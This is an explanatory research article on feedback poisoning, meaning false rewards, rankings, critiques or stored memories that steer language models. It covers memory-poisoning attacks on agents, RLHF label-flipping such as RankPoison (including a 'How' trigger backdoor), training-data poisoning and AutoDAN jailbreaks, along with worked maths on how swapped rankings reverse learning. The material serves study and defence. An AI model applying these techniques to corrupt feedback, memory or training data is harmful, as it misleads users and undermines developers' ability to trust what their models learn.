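# How false feedback in a prompt can steer a language model that learns preferences from context

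## How a model learns from feedback in its prompt, and who can alter that feedback

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The weights usually stay fixed after release, but the model's behaviour can change from one use to the next because each response also depends on the text in its prompt. That text can include feedback on earlier responses, such as a user's complaint, a score from another model or the output of a failed test. Feedback poisoning means deliberately altering, adding or reordering this feedback to change what the model learns from it.

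### From demonstrations to rewards

The context window is the text a model can read at one time, including instructions, earlier turns, retrieved documents and stored feedback. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that comes from examples in the context window, with the weights unchanged. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, in which a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Isaac Newton was English, then breaks off after "Thomas Edison was". GPT-4 supplies "American", even though the prompt conveys the task only through those two examples and contains no instruction to name nationalities.

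A demonstration is an example query paired with a response for the model to follow. A prompt with $n$ demonstrations has the form $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_{\text{test}}$, and the model responds to the final query, $x_{\text{test}}$.

Demonstrations in a prompt can change how a model answers requests in general. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) tested the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2 before any fine-tuning, when it could continue text but answered requests poorly. For each test question, a search program fetched about nine relevant question-and-answer pairs from a pool of 9,716 and added them to the prompt. These pairs raised the model's win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as judged by GPT-4, from 11.4% to 78.4%. Randomly chosen pairs raised it to 62.9%.

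Han's title is the source of the phrase "in-context alignment", but the method needs good answers to copy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, dropped that requirement. Their context consists of triplets $(x, y_i, r_i)$: a query, a response that may be quite wrong, and a reward, which is a number that says how good the response was. The model has to compare the rewards and produce something closer to the responses that scored well. In-context alignment in this sense is in-context learning from triplets of query, response and reward, so that later responses fit the preferences the rewards express. (The older sense did not disappear. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) uses the phrase for demonstrations without rewards.)

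Wang and colleagues use "alignment" for any objective that triplets can express, such as a preference for short answers or for one airline over another. The word is slightly misleading, since many readers will connect it with safety. Wang and colleagues also proved that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can in principle learn from rankings this way. The proof concerns how the network uses the rewards it gets, whether or not they are true.

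### One answer and four forms of feedback

Suppose a user asks a model for a function that returns the median of a list. The first response sorts the list and returns the element in the middle position. That works for [1, 2, 9], but for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 when the median is 2.5. Feedback on this response then enters the context window. The model uses the query, the first response and the feedback to write a second version, which averages the two middle elements when the list has an even length. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of such methods by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, divides this process into initial response, feedback and refinement. The model's weights don't change, so it may well repeat its mistake in a new conversation.

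The feedback in the middle stage can take four forms.

| Form | What the model might read about its median function |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.3 |
| Ranking | Draft B is better than draft A |
| Critique | "This goes wrong when the list has an even number of elements" |
| Test result | Input [1, 2, 3, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3 |

A reward doesn't show what to fix, and a ranking gives an order without distances. A critique, which is a judgement in words, can identify the fault, and this seems to help. Wang and colleagues compared formats on Vicuna-7b, a small open model, and found that verbal critiques improved its answers significantly more than numerical ones did. A test result depends on an expected value that somebody wrote down, even though it looks like a plain fact about the program.

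Models do not always make good use of feedback, even when it is true. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) shows how two commercial models responded to the request "be concise" after a long explanation. One rewrote the explanation in a few lines. The other promised to be concise from then on but left the explanation as it was. On four sets of hard reasoning problems, Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5, since superseded, left many problems unsolved after several rounds of critique. The team then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to use critiques better, and it came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard mathematics set. All the critiques in that training came from a teacher model that could see privileged information such as the correct solution, so the training gave no practice in doubting a critique. The experiment did not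 test whether a model that responds more readily to true critiques also responds more readily to false ones.

### Where the feedback comes from

Users are the most obvious source of false feedback. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a software travel agent that learns from ratings which flight providers its users prefer. The paper lists a sudden 400% jump in five-star ratings from a single region as one warning sign.

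Feedback can also come from other models. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a Google system, Co-Scientist, in which several copies of a model with different roles propose and assess scientific hypotheses. One copy ranks the hypotheses in a tournament, and another refines the top-ranked ones. A third condenses the reviews and debates into general feedback, which the system appends to the other copies' prompts in the next round. All of this happens without fine-tuning. A wrong ranking in such a system would determine which hypotheses get further work.

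Running code gives a model external feedback in the form of test results. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that self-correction works well when reliable external feedback is available, but they found no convincing success on general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted model. Developers therefore have good reason to connect models to test suites, search engines and human reviewers, but each connection also lets someone else's text into the prompt.

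Finally, feedback may come from stored records. An agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) often keeps records of past attempts and looks them up when a similar task arises. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, write such a record as $(q_i, a_i, Q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the task, $a_i$ is the agent's response and $Q_i$ is a stored score. This is the same triplet as before, but the model may read it weeks after the judge wrote it. Other systems store lessons in words. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists several, including Reflexion, which keeps verbal reflections on task feedback, and ReasoningBank.

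### The threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's abilities, knowledge and goals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems by these features, and its scheme applies to feedback with little change.

What the attacker can write matters most. A weak attacker can change a few existing scores, or add items by submitting ratings like any other user. A stronger one controls the judge, which makes every judgement suspect. Controlling the order of items is a separate power that requires no false statements. *Lessons from Luck* cites experiments in which shuffling the tasks changed the results of two self-improving agents. It also cites an attack in which the planted experiences are individually correct, but the agent's memory generalises them into a rule that is too broad.

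Published attacks assume quite different levels of access. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that some well-known ones need direct access to the memory store or to the agent itself, which in practice would require the user's credentials. The attacker in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) has much less access and can append text only once, to one tool result, but cannot change the user's requests, the system's instructions, the memory software or any later tool result. Someone with write access to the memory store could do more. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions overwriting correct memories, making misleading ones more prominent and making corrupted ones appear to come from a trusted source.

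An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, including the weights, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and may only be able to send queries. Black-box attackers can develop an attack on an open model and hope that it also works on the target.

The contamination rate is the fraction of feedback items that the attacker controls. With twenty items in the prompt, a rate of 10% means two false ones. Stored feedback has two rates, one for the store and one for what reaches the context window, and they can differ widely. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a memory of safe and unsafe cases that guards an agent, reports a test in which an attacker fed false labels through the normal learning process. At a contamination rate of 20%, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%,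 and wrongful refusals of harmless queries from 10.8% to 15.4%. The main reason is that the system retrieved the poisoned entries just 2.3% to 7.5% of the time, so these results may not apply to an attacker who can choose which entries the agent retrieves.

Some attackers want a system to fail generally, while others want it to behave in one particular way. NIST classifies making a system useless as an attack on its availability, and steering its output towards the attacker's purpose as an attack on its integrity. The two need different measurements. Average accuracy falls in the first case but may barely change in the second, since an agent that recommends one dishonest supplier may do everything else well.

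The earliest attacks of this family altered demonstrations, which contain no reward to falsify. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed words and characters only in the demonstrations. On one topic-classification task, their success rate against the small model LLaMA-7B rose from 59% with one demonstration to 98% with eight. ICLPoison, which He and colleagues developed on open models, also left the labels correct and cut GPT-4's accuracy by about 10%. Many-shot jailbreaking, a later related attack, fills a long context window with harmful demonstrations.

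### Random errors and chosen errors

Feedback is often wrong with no attacker involved. Wang and colleagues studied this with a small transformer on synthetic problems, replacing each reward, with probability $p$, by a random number between 0 and 1. The model's errors grew as $p$ grew. Still, random replacement has a limit that is easy to work out. If the random numbers are uniform, a response whose true reward is $r$ receives on average

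$$(1-p)\,r + \frac{p}{2}.$$

With random noise at $p = 0.4$, a good response worth 0.9 averages 0.74 and a bad one worth 0.3 averages 0.38. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.36, but the good response stays ahead on average for every $p$ below 1, so more feedback helps. An attacker who may change only those two scores can swap them, which puts the bad response ahead by the full 0.6. A result about random noise at a given contamination rate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of deliberate errors at the same rate.

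Feedback can also be wrong without anyone intending it. Asadolahi and colleagues studied agents whose stored grades come from a language model, often the agent itself. The bias of a grade is $b_i = r_i - U_i$, where $r_i$ is the grade and $U_i$ is the true worth of the response. For wrong responses, the bias was positive on average, and the most overrated mistakes also tended to have the most influence on later tasks. These errors lean in one direction, so they do not cancel out, and a second judge with the same weaknesses repeats them. The damage was modest in their main test, a benchmark of database queries. An agent with self-graded memory scored 54.0%, compared with 52.4% for an agent without memory, and correcting the stored grades raised the self-graded agent's score to 56.9%.

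### Poisoned training data and injected instructions

The same kind of triplet can also enter a model's weights, because companies collect users' votes on responses and periodically train on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks a model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one depending on the result, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. To test how far such training could go, the researchers first put the triplets into the training data themselves, as 10% of 2,000 examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials, and its score on a general test barely changed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of documents an attacker needs to plant in training data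 hardly depends on the size of the dataset, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

After such training, deleting the false votes from the log does not repair the model, and everyone who uses it gets the altered version. False feedback in the context window is easier to undo. The weights are unchanged, so deleting the text restores the model's earlier behavior unless copies remain elsewhere, as they often do in agents with memory. Yang and colleagues ran 155 sequences of tasks on five memory systems, starting each session with a fresh context window plus whatever the memory returned. All five systems were susceptible to a single planted text. Sometimes the original entry survived and was retrieved later. Sometimes the agent acted on it and stored a record of having done so, which spread the planted content to new entries, so deleting the original would no longer have been enough.

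The planted text in those tests is an injected instruction, which differs from false feedback. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines prompt injection as an attempt to redirect a system through an instruction that an attacker has placed in untrusted content. It works because, as NIST points out, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. False feedback is false evidence rather than a command, and it misleads the model because the model learns from judgements of its work, as its developers intended. A developer can tell a model to ignore commands in retrieved documents, but telling it to ignore feedback would also stop it from learning from accurate feedback.

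Memory makes it harder to separate planted commands from false feedback. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent may store this as a preference and apply it from then on. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack that contains no command at any stage. The attacker publishes a post quoting a conversation in which another agent's user expresses a preference for some tool. The victim's agent reads the post, mistakes the preference for its own user's and records it. On average, this steered agents to the attacker's tool in about 92% of attempts. A filter that searches for commands would find none in such a post or in a reward of 0.9. Averaging over many rewards would not stop a planted order to forward the invoices.

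## Why a swapped ranking can reverse what a transformer learns

The effect of a reward in a prompt, such as 0.9, depends on what the model calculates from it. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable weights can compare the rewards in its prompt and shift its answer by the same step that a standard training algorithm would take. Their formula implies that when the prompt ranks two responses in the wrong order, the answer moves the wrong way, and it moves furthest when it was already nearly right.

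### Turning a ranking into a probability

To learn from a ranking, an algorithm needs a measure of how well the ranking fits its current prediction. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one for pairs. If two responses have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that the first beats the second is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance. So do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters.

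The Plackett-Luce model extends this to longer lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. If $\tau(i)$ is the response in $i$-th place, the probability of the whole ranking is

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{e^{s_{\tau(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{N} e^{s_{\tau(j)}}}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the order from highest to lowest score has a probability of about 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) credits the model to Plackett and Luce, who developed it independently, and describes Bradley-Terry as its two-item case. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) dates the two models to 1952 and 1959, and developers now use them widely to train language models on people's preferences. Wang and colleagues asked whether a transformer could optimise the same objective just by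 reading a prompt.

Their test problem is far simpler than language. A query is a list of numbers $x$, scaled to length 1, and a response is another list $y$. The right answer is $W^*x$ for some matrix $W^*$ that the model doesn't know. The model has a matrix $W$ of its own and predicts $Wx$. The score of a response is minus its squared distance from that prediction:

$$s_i = -\lVert Wx - y_i\rVert^2.$$

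These scores come from the model's current prediction. They are separate from the rewards in the prompt, which a judge assigns and which set the order of the responses. The model learns by changing its prediction until the scores make the judge's order likely.

### One step of learning in two attention heads

The standard training algorithm is gradient descent. It takes some measure of error, here $-\log P(y_1 \succ y_2)$, and changes $W$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. When the prompt ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$, one step moves the prediction by

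$$\Delta W x = 2\eta\,\bigl[\,y_1 - (\beta_1 y_1 + \beta_2 y_2)\,\bigr].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\beta_j$ is the Bradley-Terry model's current probability that response $j$ wins. A response close to the prediction has a large $\beta$. The prediction moves in the direction from the $\beta$-weighted average of the two responses to the winner.

A transformer can't change its weights while it reads a prompt. Wang and colleagues instead have the network shift the stored responses by the amount a weight update would have shifted its predictions, but in the opposite direction. The error is the same either way because it depends on the gap between prediction and response.

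Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the context to another, do the shifting. Each head gives every item in the context a weight and returns the weighted average of the items' contents. The weights come from softmax, a function that turns numbers $z_i$ into weights proportional to $e^{z_i}$, so a big enough gap between the largest number and the rest puts nearly all the weight on the largest.

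Each item in the construction holds the query, one response and its reward. One head, which might be called the ranking head, multiplies every reward by a very large constant $\gamma$ before the softmax, so it puts all its weight on the response with the highest reward and returns $y_1$. An averaging head weights the responses by their closeness to the prediction and returns $\beta_1 y_1 + \beta_2 y_2$. The layer multiplies the ranking head's output by $-2\eta$ and the averaging head's output by $2\eta$, then adds both to every stored response, which completes the gradient step.

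Only the ranking head uses the rewards, so a false reward can affect the calculation only through that head. An earlier construction, in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), needed only one layer of linear attention, which has no softmax, to learn from ordinary demonstrations, where the prompt already contains right answers. Wang and colleagues needed softmax because their prompt contains only candidates, and the network has to find the best one.

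### Why longer rankings need more layers

Softmax can pick out the highest reward in a list, but it can't directly pick out lower-ranked ones. The construction for $N$ responses therefore selects the response with the highest reward, removes it, and repeats the process with those that remain.

Each round uses one transformer block, which has attention heads followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each item separately. The ranking head returns the best remaining response, and the averaging head returns the weighted average of all the remaining ones. An extra head returns the top reward, and the block subtracts it from every response's reward. This leaves a tiny positive remainder for the top response and negative numbers for the others, so the feed-forward network can separate the top response from the rest. The network then lowers that response's reward by a huge amount and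 moves a working copy of the response far away, where it no longer affects the averages. In the next block, the next-best response has the top reward.

After $N-1$ blocks, only one response is left, with nothing to compare it to. A single gradient step on twenty responses therefore takes 19 blocks, and $K$ steps on $N$ responses take $K(N-1)$. For comparison, Llama 2 has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues mention a shallower alternative with a separate head for each response, but its thresholds would need resetting whenever the rewards changed.

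Real language models also process text from left to right, so an item can use only what came before it. In a version of the construction for such models, each item takes a step based on the ranking of the items up to that point. The best response so far counts as the winner, even if a better one comes later.

### What a false label does

Wang and colleagues did not calculate the effect of a swapped label, but their formula gives it after a line of algebra. Suppose that $y_1$ really is better. Because $\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1$, a true label moves the prediction by

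$$2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1 - y_2),$$

and a swapped label moves it by

$$2\eta\,\beta_1\,(y_2 - y_1).$$

Swapping the ranking reverses the direction. It also changes the size, because $\beta_1$ replaces $\beta_2$. As the prediction gets closer to the better response, $\beta_1$ grows and $\beta_2$ shrinks, so true labels have less effect and false labels have more.

Suppose the responses are single numbers, $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = -1$, the right answer is 1, the current prediction is 0.5, and $\eta = 0.1$. Then $\beta_1$ is about 0.88 and $\beta_2$ about 0.12, so the averaging head returns 0.76 whatever the label. With a true label, the ranking head returns 1, and the prediction rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.76), or about 0.05. With a swapped label, the ranking head returns −1, and the prediction falls by 0.2 × (1 + 0.76), or about 0.35, which is roughly seven times the rise from a true label.

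This imbalance comes from how gradient descent works, so better engineering would not remove it. Gradient descent takes big steps when the evidence contradicts the current prediction, which is also how it corrects a mistaken model. If the prediction had been −0.5, a true label would have moved it by +0.35. The formula is the same whether the surprising label is true or false.

Now suppose that labels for this pair arrive again and again, and a fraction $p$ of them are swapped. The average step is

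$$2\eta\,(\beta_2 - p)\,(y_1 - y_2),$$

which is zero when $\beta_2 = p$. In the example this happens at a prediction of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With 10% of the labels swapped, the prediction settles around 0.55, a little over halfway from the midpoint to the right answer. At 40% it settles around 0.10, and at 50% it settles at the midpoint. Repetition therefore gives some protection, because the prediction stays on the correct side of the midpoint as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. Swapped labels can still move it much closer to the midpoint, and a model that takes a single step from a single label has no such protection.

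(A side effect is that perfectly accurate labels don't lead to the right answer either. $\beta_2$ never quite reaches zero, so the prediction creeps past 1 and keeps going. It would settle at exactly 1 if about 1.8% of the labels were false. A ranking conveys which response is better but not where to stop.)

Longer lists are more fragile than one might guess. The steps below are for three responses, 1, 0 and −1, again with a prediction of 0.5 and $\eta = 0.1$. These figures also come from the formula, not an experiment.

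| Ranking in the prompt, best first | Movement of the prediction |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 (true order) | +0.14 |
| 0, 1, −1 (top two swapped) | −0.03 |
| 1, −1, 0 (bottom two swapped) | −0.06 |
| −1, 1, 0 (worst response promoted to first) | −0.18 |
| −1, 0, 1 (complete reversal) | −0.38 |

Swapping two adjacent responses in the ranking is enough to reverse the step, even when the best response stays first. This is because ranking −1 above 0 contradicts a prediction of 0.5 so strongly that it outweighs the true part of the ranking. A defender who checked only whether the top-ranked response was the best would miss the swap.

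### Order, size and the choice of target

In the proof's limit, $\gamma \to \infty$, the ranking head depends only on the order of the rewards. Raising a bad response's reward from 0.91 to 50 gains an attacker nothing if 0.91 already put it first. But reversing the order of two nearly equal rewards has as much effect as if they were far apart. If an agent's records give one airline 0.81 and another 0.80, an attacker who works for the second airline needs to change only one score by 0.02, and a filter for implausible scores would not catch the change.

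No trained network has an infinite $\gamma$, so reversing a near-tie has a smaller effect than it would in that limit. If $\gamma$ is 10, rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give the ranking head weights of about 55% and 45%, and reversing them changes little. With rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the higher one. How much an attacker gains from reversing a near-tie depends on how sharply the network separates rewards, which the theorem does not specify.

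A rival construction leads to different advice for the attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, chose weights with which an attention layer adds up the responses in proportion to their scores:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i.$$

If one first subtracts the average score from each $r_i$, this matches a step of REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for learning from rewards, in a simplified model of the output layer. The step now depends on the size of the scores. If the responses 1 and −1 have true scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the step is $+0.3\eta$, and swapping the scores makes it $-0.3\eta$. Raising only the lower score, from 0.3 to 9, makes it $-4.05\eta$, more than thirteen times as large. Kaneko and Baldwin also prove a limit on how far the layer can shift the model's output, but the limit grows with the square of the largest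 score, so it gives little protection unless something else caps the scores. Clipping every reward to a fixed range would block the inflated score but would not help when the swapped scores are nearly equal.

### The experiments with random noise

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic tasks like those described above. For each task they drew a random query and a random true matrix, then made 20 responses by mixing the right answer with noise. Each response's reward $r_i$ was the fraction of the right answer in the mix, so the rewards were accurate. A 20-layer GPT-2-style network, trained on many such tasks, then predicted the right answer from varying numbers of examples. The team averaged the network's errors over 256 new tasks and compared them with those of gradient descent run directly on the same examples. Gradient descent did better with few examples, but the transformer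 did slightly better with about 14 or more.

The team replaced each reward with a random value with probability $p$, testing $p$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The noise hurt both gradient descent and the transformer.

Random replacement often leaves a pair of responses in the right order by luck, so it does less damage than the contamination rates suggest. At a rate of $p$, the chance that two responses drawn at random are in the wrong order is $\tfrac{2}{3}p - \tfrac{1}{6}p^2$. That is 16% at $p = 0.25$, 41% at $p = 0.75$ and never more than 50%. At the same 25% contamination rate, an attacker who controls five of the twenty rewards could move the five worst responses to the top in reverse order. That would put 85 of the 190 pairs, or 45%, in the wrong order, which random noise would match only at about $p = 0.85$. The attacker also chooses which response comes first, and the experiment did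 not test anything like that.

Experiments with the same network tested the theory's architecture. A 5-layer version did much worse, and adding layers beyond 15 helped little. The network could hardly solve the task without softmax or without the feed-forward parts. It struggled with one head, while three heads did about as well as six. This matches a three-head construction, but each head had a fixed width of 32, so the one-head network was also much narrower.

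Some of these results do not fully fit the construction. The construction needs 19 blocks for a single step of gradient descent on 20 items, yet 15 layers were nearly enough. The gradient descent in the comparison ran for 50 rounds, which would take up to 950 blocks, and a 20-layer network matched it. The trained network must therefore use a shorter computation. The ablations support the view that ranking needs softmax, depth and several heads, but they do not show that the network performs the steps in the proof.

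### Critiques of real language models

For real language, Wang and colleagues used BBQ, a bias benchmark. One of its questions describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a taxi on an app, and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that nobody can know, but a model that relies on stereotypes picks the grandfather. Other versions of the questions supply the missing fact, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer.

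The models were Vicuna-7b and Llama2-7b-chat, both from 2023. Each answered a question, reviewed its own answer for bias, and answered again. The second answers were better in most categories, with physical appearance on Llama 2 as the exception. On Vicuna, categories with more accurate self-reviews tended to improve more.

A controlled test then replaced the self-review with a critique based on the answer key, which the researchers swapped for a wrong one with probability $p$. Vicuna's final accuracy fell almost linearly as $p$ rose from 0 to 1. This is closer to an attack than the synthetic noise was, because a wrong critique here is the opposite of the true one, and at $p = 1$ every critique is false. However, the linear fall shows little about how the model weighs evidence, because each question came with only one critique and Vicuna never saw several that disagreed. Its average accuracy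 had to be linear in $p$, since it combines the accuracy after true critiques, with weight $1 - p$, and the accuracy after false ones, with weight $p$.

The form of the critique also mattered, with verbal critiques working better than numerical ones. The verbal critique was a free-form review of the answer for possible stereotypes, while the "numerical" one was a fixed closing sentence that called the answer biased or unbiased. A scale from 0 to 1 might have worked better than this yes-or-no verdict. Step-by-step reasoning followed by a verdict worked best, though on the ambiguous questions alone, a standardised verdict also worked surprisingly well. Wang and colleagues suggest that words act as a finer-grained reward. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't cover it, because it attaches only a number to each response.

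They also varied the number of rounds. With a true critique each time, Vicuna kept improving for up to three rounds. With its own critiques it began to get worse after about one. A later formula, from *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, gives the accuracy after $t$ rounds as

$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Upp} - \alpha^t\,(\text{Upp} - \text{Acc}_0),$$

where Upp is a ceiling and $\alpha$ sets the speed of approach. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a model that starts below its ceiling gains less each round but never loses ground, so the formula doesn't describe the decline that Vicuna showed. Size mattered as well. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, from the Qwen-1.5 series, couldn't correct itself even when the critiques were true, and so it presumably had little to lose from false ones.

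The paper's most striking results concern jailbreaks, though they are now mainly of historical interest. After each response, the model was asked whether what it had written was harmful or improper, and it then revised its answer. This cut the success rate on Vicuna from 95% to 1% for an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and from 91% to 29% for AutoDAN, which hides the request in persuasive prose.

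The AutoDAN result depended on a small change in procedure. In the first version, the model reread the original request before revising, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. AutoDAN's text includes an instruction to ignore whatever came before, which by then included the model's own accurate critique. The team got the lower figure by asking for a revision without repeating the request. Another version put three stored examples of harmful queries, responses and checks at the start of every prompt. It cut the first attack's success rate to 2% and took much less computing time, but the defence depends on stored feedback, which someone with write access could alter.

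### From suitable weights to trained models

The theorem shows that some weights let a transformer learn from rankings in this way, but not that training produces them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised this objection to earlier constructions in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, and most of it applies here too. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the hand-built matrices that direct attention would be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's real matrices look nothing like that. The ranking head is similarly sparse, since it uses one coordinate and ignores the rest. Shen and colleagues also point out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas in-context learning is known to depend heavily on the order of the demonstrations. They also object that the older construction changes with the number of examples, as does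 the one by Wang and colleagues, which needs $N-1$ blocks for $N$ responses.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gives explicit weights that let a transformer implement two standard algorithms for learning from rewards, and reports that transformers trained specifically for the task recover the same block structure. Such constructions can therefore describe what a network learns, at least when the network is simple and is trained for exactly that skill.

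*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) summarises experiments in which transformers trained on regression problems failed on prompts from a different distribution, although a true regression algorithm would have handled them. A prompt full of false rankings is also unlike the training data, so two networks that behave alike on accurate rankings may behave differently under attack.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, tested something close to this. Their prompts held 40 examples of a regression problem, with right answers instead of rewards. They proved that an attacker can force a one-layer linear transformer, which effectively takes one gradient step, to make any prediction by changing one label. The step adds up the labels, so one big enough label outweighs the rest. Eight-layer GPT-2-type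 networks were harder to steer through the labels, and usually several had to be false, but changing the input part of a single example was enough. The attack computed for one gradient step spoiled these deeper networks' predictions but did not produce the output the attacker wanted. A calculation like the one for swapped labels may therefore be better at predicting that a model's answer will get worse than at predicting what the answer will be.

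If the two responses are fixed, an attacker who falsifies their ranking can move the prediction by at most $2\eta$ times the distance between them, and only along the line that joins them. This limit disappears if the attacker can also write the responses. In the worked example, planting a response of −10 and ranking it first would move the prediction by −2.2 in one step.

One assumption in the proof acts as a false label. Wang and colleagues add the network's first guess to the list as an extra response and assume that it has the lowest reward. If the guess is 0.5 and the prompt ranks 1 above −1, the full list is 1, −1, 0.5, which puts a bad response above a decent guess. By the formula for three items, the prediction then moves by −0.20, although the judge made no mistake. If the judge's label is swapped, the prediction moves by −0.27. The worked examples above leave out this extra item.

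The evidence on whether general language models use scores at all is mixed. Kaneko and Baldwin showed five open models eight scored outputs at a time and measured how much each output's probability rose. Higher scores went with larger rises, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.74, and shuffling the scores brought the correlation to about zero. But the prompts listed the outputs from worst to best, so the highest score always came last, and position could explain part of the effect. Erasing the models' internal representation of the scores did weaken the correlation, most of all in the later layers, which suggests that the scores had some influence. By contrast, *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models improve at tasks and found that flipping, randomising or removing the rewards made hardly any difference. The arithmetic of swapped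 labels is therefore a safer guide to transformers trained specifically to learn from rankings or rewards than to a general chatbot with a few scores in its prompt.

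## Corrupted rankings: flipped training labels and text planted in ranked documents

Much of the evidence on false rankings comes from attacks on training data, which alter a model's weights. In later work, researchers planted text in documents to corrupt the rankings a language model makes when it compares them at run time. Such a ranking can become feedback for a second model, so both lines of work are relevant to feedback poisoning, although the researchers weren't studying feedback in a prompt.

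### Choosing which labels to flip

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human rankings to train a language model in two stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs. With either method, an annotator who lies about which response is better can affect the finished model.

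In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023; a different team from the one behind the transformer proof) studied how to choose which labels to flip. Their attack, RankPoison, is designed to make a model's answers longer without making them noticeably more harmful. Commercial models often charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), so longer answers cost more. The team used a dataset of about 330,000 pairs that annotators had labelled for harmlessness. RankPoison uses three steps to select the labels to flip.

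First, RankPoison keeps only pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one, since flipping the others would teach the reward model to favor shorter responses. Second, it filters out pairs where a flip would visibly damage safety. Let $d$ be the gap between the scores that a reward model trained on unflipped labels gives the winner and the loser. The training loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and after a flip it is $-\log\sigma(-d)$. The flip therefore raises the loss by $d$, so flipping a pair with a small gap barely disturbs the reward model. RankPoison keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps, up to a quarter of the dataset. Third, it sorts these by how much longer the losing response is and flips those with the largest difference, until it has flipped 5% of all labels.

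The team then trained LLaMA-7B on the result.

| Labels flipped | Average answer, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5%, chosen by RankPoison | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |
| 5%, RankPoison without the filter | 116 | 82% | 16.7% |

The "random" flips had already passed the first step, so every one of them favoured a longer response. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of the filter and of choosing flips by disparity. Because the number of flips was the same, it shows that chosen flips have more effect than an equal number of random ones, but not that a few chosen flips have more effect than many random ones. When the team flipped only 1% of the labels, RankPoison lost its advantage.

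Randomly flipping training labels left the reward model's accuracy at telling safe responses from harmful ones unchanged at 69.9%, but the language model trained on it gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. A developer who tested only the reward model would have missed the damage.

In a backdoor version, the team flipped labels only on questions containing the word "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of these questions and to 54% of the others. The attack also affected questions without "How", raising the share of harmful answers from 8.5% to 14.3%. The same method works for other traits. Flipping 5% of labels towards responses with more exclamation marks raised the share of answers containing one from 1.7% to 76.3%.

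RankPoison needs access to the whole dataset but not to the honest reward model, since an off-the-shelf moderation model worked about equally well as the filter. The team also tested a defence that discards the 5% of training examples with the highest loss. It cut the average answer from 86 tokens to 77 but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. Many of the discarded examples were probably unflipped, because the filter had picked pairs on which a flip hardly raises the loss.

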